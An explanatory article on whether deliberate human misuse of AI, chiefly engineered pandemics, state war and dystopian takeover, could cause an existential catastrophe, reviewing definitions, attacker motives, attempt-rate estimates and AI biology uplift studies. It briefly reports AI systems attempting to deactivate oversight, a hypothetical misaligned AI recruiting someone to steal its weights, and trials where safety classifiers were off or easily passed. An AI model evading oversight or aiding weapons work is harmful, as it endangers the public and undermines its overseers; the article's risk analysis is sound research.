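# Whether human misuse of AI could cause an existential catastrophe without power-seeking AI

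## What would count as an existential catastrophe from misuse

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most writing on how AI could cause one concerns systems that escape human control and act against human interests. In misuse, by contrast, the AI does what its user asks, and the user deliberately does harm with its help. That person might be a terrorist who wants a biological weapon, an officer planning an attack on another country's computer networks, or a ruler who wants to manipulate a whole population. Researchers disagree about whether such harm could end humanity or ruin its future for good, or whether the survivors would always recover.

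A worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible is a global catastrophe, not an existential one. Much of the argument about misuse depends on this distinction, but people often blur it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both believers and critics used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

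The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in 2002. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises it as the risk that intelligent life originating on Earth is wiped out, or survives but permanently loses most of its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three types by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which humans survive without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

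Extinction is the only one of these outcomes that an observer could recognise with certainty. A society might lose its industry and its states for centuries and still recover, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, recovery need not recreate today's institutions. Failure to recover by some date would not prove that recovery will never come. Anyone who predicts an unrecoverable collapse therefore has to explain why people would remain unable to rebuild, not just show that the damage would be enormous. The same applies to dystopia, which would be existential if people had lost every realistic means of changing course, even if they were numerous and prosperous.

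Some writers have tried to make the categories measurable. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, requires for dystopia a less than 50% chance of returning to earlier levels within 1,000 years. For collapse, it requires that no group of survivors exceed the minimum viable population, the smallest number that can sustain itself by reproduction. This test for collapse is far stricter than Ord's, since people below that number are dying out anyway. Ten million survivors in scattered villages who could never rebuild would be a collapse by Ord's definition but a dystopia by the essay's.

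### Misuse, accident and misalignment

One way to separate the routes to harm is to ask who has bad intent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, do this with four headings:

- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs an AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
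- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It gives confident answers that it "knows" to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

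Defining misuse as use against the developer's intent is too narrow for this question. It would exclude a government that builds its own AI and uses it to attack its neighbours, and such a government may be the most dangerous misuser. It makes more sense to count any harm that a person deliberately causes with AI, whoever built the system.

Other authors define misuse differently, so two who write about it may have quite different events in mind. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts every existential risk that comes from human decisions as misuse, including forms of social decay that nobody planned, and reserves "accident" for takeover by a misaligned AI. More commonly, "accident" means harm that nobody intended, which is close to what DeepMind calls a mistake. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents and misuse in one pathway and put misaligned goals in another.

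A power-seeking AI gains resources, influence or freedom from human control to pursue its own goals. An obedient AI carries out its user's instructions, including harmful ones, and has no conflicting goals. If a user orders it to buy computing time or break into a network, it may do so very effectively, but the resources still serve the user's purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki write that misuse can occur even when the system does exactly what the user intends.

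Real cases could mix the categories. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A catastrophe that started that way would not show that misuse alone is enough to cause one.

### Why a route without power-seeking matters

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI depends on power-seeking. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets it out in six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power with serious effects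 (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage); (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says this is not the only version of the worry.

The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as resources and self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals, but agents don't always pursue what would help them. Money would help almost anyone, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires a stronger claim, that a wide range of AI systems are likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines a leading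 informal argument and a leading mathematical argument for this claim and concludes that neither establishes it.

That conclusion is open to dispute. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply to similar objections that an AI with an open-ended goal could always benefit from more power, and that a sufficiently superior system could take it with little effort or risk. The observational evidence has also changed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. Two years later, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cited several, including attempts to deactivate oversight, though they add that the systems' written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside them.

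Misuse could cause a catastrophe however this dispute ends, because a human can give an AI a dangerous goal even if it would not develop one itself. Someone whom Thorstad completely persuades still has to consider misuse.

Success at alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what their designers or users want, would not remove the problem either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Misaligned AGI may take over, while aligned AGI would give enormous power to the people who direct it, and they could use it to establish a dictatorship. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, because a system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to a malicious operator. They think this tradeoff may be avoidable,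 since some approaches to alignment need not add to misuse risk.

### A chain of four factors

The misuse route has demanding premises of its own. For a catastrophe that begins with an attack, they form a chain:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(weapon works, given an attempt) × P(worldwide mass death, given a working weapon) × P(no survivors or no recovery, given mass death)

Each probability after P(attempt) assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the factors can be multiplied without assuming that they are independent. If, hypothetically, each of the four were one in ten, the result would be one in 10,000. Sienicki and Sienicki use only two terms, the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the probability that such a catastrophe ends in a permanent loss. The longer chain splits the first of these into three because intent, technical success and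 worldwide spread require different kinds of evidence.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg similarly divide extinction risks by how they start to cause damage, how they reach global scale and how they reach everyone. The matching layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience. As the reference entry *Defense in depth* explains, if the chances of getting past each layer multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. Responding faster to outbreaks could therefore reduce the danger even if nothing could be done about people's motives.

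The probabilities are simple to multiply but easy to get wrong, because the same advance in AI might encourage more people to attempt an attack, help them build a better weapon, and help defenders contain it. The estimates therefore all need to assume the same level of AI capability. An analyst would be mistaken to multiply P(attempt) for today's world by P(worldwide mass death) for a world with far more capable AI.

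Permanent dystopia does not fit neatly into the chain. A small group with an obedient AI could take control of a country, and eventually the world, without weapons of mass destruction or mass death. The humans, not the AI, would be seeking power. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this with a separate term for existential outcomes that happen without a prior civilisation-scale catastrophe, and they warn against dropping the term unless one is willing to assume that its probability is zero.

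Mass manipulation is also hard to classify. It might be how such a regime takes hold, or it might be a risk factor, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely but cannot cause one alone. For instance, a population that has stopped believing health officials would cope worse with an engineered pandemic, making worldwide mass death more likely. Martin puts the loss of shared truth under "decay", a category with high plausibility and moderate to low severity, because no obvious path leads from it to existential catastrophe. Those ratings are based on Martin's first intuitions.

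### How far apart the thresholds lie

Discussions of catastrophic risk draw their numerical lines in very different places. For a world population of 8.2 billion they work out as follows.

| Threshold | Deaths | Survivors | Share of humanity dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 100,000 | almost 8.2 billion | about 0.001%, or one person in 82,000 |
| 10% of humanity | 820 million | 7.38 billion | 10% |
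| 95% of humanity | 7.79 billion | 410 million | 95% |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | nearly 8.2 billion | under 5,000 | more than 99.9999% |

Death tolls understate the gap between mass death and near-extinction. A catastrophe that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would kill about ten times as many people as one that killed 10% of humanity, but the number of survivors would be smaller by a factor of almost 1.5 million. Even a weapon that killed 95% of all people would leave 410 million alive, more than the population of the United States. To bring that number below 5,000, something would have to kill all but one in 82,000 of them.

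The threshold for "worldwide mass death" also affects how much of the difficulty of reaching extinction falls on each factor in the chain. If the threshold is 10% of humanity, which *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses for a global catastrophe, nearly all the difficulty falls on the final factor, failure to recover. If it is 95%, worldwide mass death becomes much less likely and failure to recover becomes more likely. The same essay takes the view that a 95% loss would be enough to bring civilisation down, but this is a claim about recovery and needs separate support. Evidence that AI makes an attack with 100,000 deaths more likely is relevant to attempts and working weapons, but is of very little use for estimating the risk of extinction.

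### Existential, or catastrophic but bounded

*Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that misuse could be existential in scale. Advanced AI may compress decades of research into a few years, so new weapons could arrive faster than the safeguards against them. The organisation worries most about engineered pathogens, but it also takes seriously weapons that nobody has thought of yet, noting that physicists first theorised about nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima. It thinks cyberattacks alone would not come near an extinction-level event, and that terrorists are less likely than large companies and powerful states to control an AI that can invent new weapons of mass destruction. The 2023 contest essay goes further, rating existential catastrophe about as likely from AI under human control as from AI that has escaped it.

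On the opposing view, misuse could kill a great many people, perhaps more than any war, and still leave enough survivors to recover, because people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and in some cases would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki do not draw this conclusion, but they put the burden of proof on those who reject it, arguing that a process that devastates the world's institutions needs an additional mechanism to eliminate everyone who is left. Carlsmith makes a related point about technological accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to contain, but it is not trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against every attempt to stop it. A released weapon is more like contamination in this respect, although the people who released it may keep trying to cause harm.

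In the comments on the contest essay, one reader objected that early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production would work against an AI-designed pandemic much as they do against other pandemics. The reader also doubted that AI below superhuman level could do the most frightening things people describe. The authors replied that AI might produce highly novel strains, and their essay had already argued that attackers hold a large advantage over defenders. Neither side had much data. The reader's doubt about AI below superhuman level leaves open what a far more capable system could do for an attacker, and most of the case for existential misuse rests on such systems.

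## Who would try to kill everyone, and how many could

A misuse catastrophe would require someone who wants to cause mass death and is able to attempt it. Most people who want to do this have no suitable weapon, and few of those who could build one would ever do so. The probability of an attempt depends on how many people have both the motive and the ability, and AI could raise that number without making anyone more violent.

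### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a science student could build an atomic bomb from household materials. Real bombs require several kilograms of fissile material, which is so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the alternative history, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the ingredients from the world, and Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

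Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

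"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. If 15% of people died today, almost 7 billion would still be alive, so the hypothesis could be true even if misuse could never cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter, existential version but does not argue for it, and he treats even the weaker version as an open question.

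The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

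Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,200 people worldwide. He suggests that halving the residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so devastation might take hundreds of attackers or just one. If one is enough, 4,100 potential attackers are almost as dangerous as 8,200. Reducing the residual would help more while only a small group of specialists could use the technology, since laboratories could screen the people they hire.

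The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking. Many people in technology warn of such a trend, but Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows it for any of these harms. This is a good reason to distrust claims that the danger is already rising, but a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because a single discovery could make destruction easy without any gradual trend beforehand.

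### Who has wanted everyone dead

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) asks who would press a button that ended the human species. Such a person would have to want everyone else dead and also be willing to die. This rules out most political terrorists, who want to change the world and want at least their own people to live in it afterwards. Some religious groups have wanted to destroy the world and others have committed mass suicide, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two.

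| Actor | Aim | Intended survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Start an apocalyptic war | Its followers and people "with great karma" |
| RISE, a radical environmental group | Kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth | A small group of revolutionaries |
| Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | End industrial civilisation | Humanity, without modern technology |
| Heaven's Gate, an American cult | Leave Earth by collective suicide | Not applicable: it attacked nobody else |
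| Soviet biological weapons programme | Military advantage | The Soviet population |

Aum Shinrikyo came closest to acting on such an ambition. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, believed that the cult had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The cult wanted destruction on a vast scale but did not want to be destroyed itself. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) recounts that the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a machine to cause earthquakes. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

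Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of belief that could lead a group to seek human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Some groups think that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Others put the rest of nature above humanity. The Gaia Liberation Front, for example, calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer" in its manifesto. The third is an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who took this view to its limit might see killing everyone as a kindness, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the view.

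Individuals are harder to rule out. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's roughly 8 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief. They are reassured that one person can do much less than a group, and that a group needs a shared ideology, since few ideologies call for extinction. This protection would weaken if an obedient AI could do the work of the other group members, because a lone attacker would no longer have to persuade anyone to join.

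The record contains a few groups that wanted nearly everyone dead, but none that clearly wanted to leave no survivors. Most attackers have wanted revenge, coercion or victory. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker could cause a worldwide disaster without wanting extinction. Torres warns that someone with a lesser aim might misjudge a weapon's effects. For the first factor in the chain, an attempt should therefore include any deliberate use of a weapon that could cause worldwide mass death, whatever the user's goal. Motive matters again later, because RISE would have protected some people whom an attacker who wanted no survivors would have hunted down.

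### Whether motive and ability meet

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the people most able to release a plague may be among the least likely to want to. Such a person probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but cannot acquire the same skills. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the abilities of a virologist.

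The pattern has exceptions. Kaczynski was a talented mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefence researcher. These cases show that capable people can have the motive, but they are few. Amodei notes that none of the attackers used a contagious agent, and he thinks even they lacked the ability to do so.

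It is difficult to tell from the record whether mass-casualty bioterrorism is rare because few people want to commit it or because those who do don't know how. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technology has been the main obstacle and that large numbers of people and groups would have the motive if the weapons were widely available. If so, AI could greatly increase the number of attempts, but it would make much less difference if motive is scarcer than know-how.

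We can infer little from the good behaviour of trained biologists about people who have never had their skills. School shootings show that some people without special training want to kill strangers and die themselves. Torres thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. But that is a guess about people who chose to attack their own school with guns and bombs.

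Amodei raises a similar doubt, which he calls the best objection to his own argument. Being able to carry out an attack does not mean that anyone will. A biological attack might infect the attacker, would not satisfy fantasies of armed combat, and could require months of patience that most disturbed people lack. He replies that these deterrents offer weak protection. Motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will prepare for a long time, and even a very rare motive has to arise only once. He would still bet against an attack happening immediately once one became widely possible.

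Amodei's reply is persuasive about attacks with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", since a single determined person might be able to carry one out if AI supplied the missing skill. The reply gives much less reason to expect extinction, because the same person would need a far more destructive weapon to kill everyone.

### States have the means but little reason

Governments have far greater resources than any cult. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a programme to develop them. It was preparing for war with its rivals and had nothing to gain from the death of its own population. Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, reporting on a forecasting tournament held in 2022, counted Japan, in its war against China, as the only state that killed at least 1,000 people with biological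 weapons in the twentieth century. They found no suspected attack on that scale by anyone other than a state.

The biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt told a US congressional committee that a powerful state would gain little from a pandemic weapon, because it would kill indiscriminately and spread back to the country that released it (Esvelt 2021, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*). Vaccinating the whole population beforehand would probably alert foreign intelligence agencies. Even if a state could build a weapon that spared its own people, their survival would reveal who was responsible and invite mass retaliation. Many forecasters in the tournament agreed that biological weapons have limited strategic value, and one asked why a state would choose them over weapons it could aim.

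Deterrence is an exception, because a government can benefit from a weapon it hopes never to use. A weak regime without nuclear weapons might want a pandemic weapon as what Esvelt calls a "dead-hand" switch, a threat of mass death if the regime falls. Even if the regime did not want extinction, it would need its enemies to believe that the weapon would be released, and the arrangements that made the threat believable could also lead to a release. Esvelt thought in 2021 that such regimes generally could not do the basic research required, but AI systems that can do research may remove that obstacle.

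A state might also miscalculate. Torres gives the example of a government that wants to dominate its region with nuclear missiles and has to judge how many it can fire without causing a nuclear winter that kills its own people too. Bostrom describes a more general problem he calls a "safe first strike". If whichever side attacks first will survive almost unharmed, two governments that would both prefer peace may each attack for fear of the other. Partly for such reasons, Martin ranks war as the greatest misuse threat, above terrorist attacks. Rival powers may come to believe that whoever leads in AI will win everything, and automated military systems may make mistakes that escalate a conflict.

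A weapon can also be released by accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Such a leak is not strictly misuse, because nobody intends the harm, but it can happen only if people have deliberately made a weapon. Torres thinks that far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose.

### How many attempts to expect

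For individuals and small groups, a simple formula gives the expected number of attempts:

expected attempts per year = people with the skill × share of them who try in a given year

Estimates of how many people have the skill come largely from Esvelt. In 2021 testimony, Esvelt starts with the more than two million people worldwide who had received a relevant doctorate over 30 years. Esvelt assumes that one in twenty had the right kind of laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough to assemble a known virus. This leaves just over 5,000 people, and Esvelt adds that the number of capable technicians and students may be comparable. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. With one in ten at both steps, the number of capable doctorate holders would be over 20,000. In the Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt gives a figure of at least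 30,000 people.

Suppose that 30,000 people have the skill and that one in a million of them would act each year. The expected number of attempts is 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. If AI multiplied the number of skilled people by 100, to 3 million, the expected number would rise to 3 a year. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year would rise from 3% to 95%.

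| Share who try each year | Attempts a year, 30,000 skilled | Attempts a year, 3 million skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Nobody has measured what share of people would try to kill everyone. Bostrom's "one person in a million" describes how many people belong to the apocalyptic residual, so 3 million skilled people would include about three potential attackers in total, not three new ones every year. It therefore doesn't directly support the middle row. Bostrom was also thinking of people who would destroy a city, and fewer may be willing to kill everyone.

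History cannot narrow the figure down much either. If 30,000 people had the skill for ten years and one in a million of them acted each year, there would still be a 74% chance of no attempts in that time. If one in 100,000 acted each year, the chance would be 5%. Ten years without an attempt would therefore be evidence against the top row of the table but would not help us choose between the other two. The real evidence is weaker still, because failed attempts may never come to light.

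The calculation also assumes that newly skilled people are as peaceful as the old experts, but they would be less peaceful if Amodei is right about motive and ability. If the original 30,000 made attempts at a rate of one in 10 million a year and the newcomers at one in a million, a hundredfold increase in skilled people would raise attempts nearly a thousandfold, from 0.003 to almost 3 a year.

### Why most attempts would fail

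This calculation counts attempts whether or not they succeed. Esvelt's estimates cover people who could assemble a virus already known to scientists, and the testimony states that, as far as anyone knew in 2021, nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had money, members and years to prepare, but still fell far short of its aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that such groups' ambitions have vastly exceeded their capabilities, and they rate the chance of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term.

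In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson model an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Weak actors are far more numerous than powerful ones but more likely to fail at each step. A successful attack that requires many steps is therefore likely to come from a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an expert team has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step and a novice has a 50% chance. Over ten steps, the team succeeds about 60% of the time and the novice about 0.1%. Even if 100 novices tried for every expert team, the teams would account for about six times as many successes as the novices. With only three steps, the novices would account for about 15 times as many successes as the teams.

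AI could help novices by removing steps or making each one easier. If it raised a novice's chance at each of the ten steps from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing all of them would rise from about 0.1% to almost 11%. At three attempts a year, novices would produce a working weapon about once every three years instead of about once every 340 years.

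## How much AI helps people make biological weapons

The success rates in that example, 50% and 80% a step, are hypothetical. Real measurements come from uplift studies, in which researchers give some people AI and others only the internet, then compare the two groups. These studies are evidence about the second factor in the chain, the probability that a weapon works once someone attempts to make one. Asking volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen would be irresponsible, so the studies use substitutes such as harmless organisms or exam questions. The results depend heavily on the substitute, as AI has helped novices much more with exam questions than with laboratory work.

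### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory experiment on this question took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques. They had eight weeks to learn skills that scientists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and practised on a virus that does not cause disease. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, made no detectable difference to how many people completed the work.

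The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. They then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, where they received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

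The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). With so few successes, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

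AI users did better on some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of the DNA task.

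After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the tasks were independent, gains of that size on three tasks would multiply to almost 2.9. But the same model estimated that AI made completing all three only 1.32 times as likely. Small gains therefore don't always compound as they did in the ten-step example, since someone who gets through the easy steps sooner may still be stuck at the hard one.

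Fewer people finished than most forecasters had expected. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, and the researchers had assumed even higher rates when they decided how many people to recruit. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

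The trial also provided a missing baseline for how well novices manage without AI. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes in a post for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that experts had disagreed sharply about this. About one in 15 novices completed the three tasks with only the internet and at most 156 hours in the laboratory.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested each task separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. In other ways the participants had a harder time than an attacker would. They could not study at home, ask questions on forums or email an expert, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker might keep trying for years, with better models each year.

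### Bad advice from the models

Only 12 of the 77 AI users completed the DNA task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many participants ordered several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 people who ordered materials used a wrong combination, and another four used a wrong method. Researchers from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, and the policy institute RAND found this by checking the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before that check, the low completion rate looked like a failure of hands-on skill, because 56 of the 60 had apparently ordered the right materials.

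That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded at the bench, about twice the 21% success rate that the original count implied. Choosing the pieces can be done entirely at a computer, so the models should have been especially useful for it, but they often gave incorrect advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They think a new trial could find greater uplift. Only 12 of the 29 people who started with a workable plan (41%) completed the task. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same rate, roughly 25 would have completed it, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

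A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found that AI could mislead beginners. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which did not have this problem, but users complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

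Three of the five AI users succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five others. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI users had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but its counts add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the difference harder to interpret. The pilot is more useful as a guide to running such studies than as a measurement of how much AI helps.

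### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Many people think that lacking it will stop a novice with a chatbot from making a biological weapon. Historical studies give this view some support. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even state programmes struggled because essential know-how belonged to teams and was hard to pass on in documents.

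Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. Some is muscle memory, some is judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, and some exists only in a group used to working together. They think the risk of misuse depends more on how long each skill takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it at all.

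Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a long procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that the hardest of these skills are real barriers, but believe the simplest forms of biological misuse require only the foundational ones. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at high school, compete each year at iGEM, a contest in engineering living things.

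The Active Site trial gives some support to both sides. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, and experts expected novices to find it difficult, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. This suggests that not every manual skill is a serious obstacle. But few people completed all three tasks, and most participants who had a workable plan for the DNA task could not carry it out.

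Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This suggests that watching someone do the work can teach some of what text cannot. But videos are available to everyone, so they lower the barrier to doing the work and also reduce the need for AI. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded a photograph to a model.

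Jia and colleagues estimated the learning times from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than measuring them. Unlike an attacker, students also have teachers, working equipment and no need for secrecy. Even so, if the estimates are roughly right, lack of practice would mostly delay a patient attacker rather than stop one. Most beginners fail in the first eight weeks, but that is too short a time to show how many would still fail after two years.

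### Tests at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference on tasks that involve no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did coding tasks, usually one each.

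In the main result, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). AI raised accuracy more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in virus experiments, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2% without AI. The answers are hard to guess because a person must pick every correct statement from a list.

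These scores don't mean that the novices had gained a virologist's expertise. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and on most of the tests the best model working alone did better than novices with AI. Some novices may have improved their scores mainly by copying the model's answers, which is easier than using them in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on a long virology task for which all participants received the key research paper. This may be because much of AI's usual benefit comes from finding the right source.

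In this study, nearly 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Active Site, by contrast, had switched the classifiers off, so its results describe what the models could do for someone they did not refuse.

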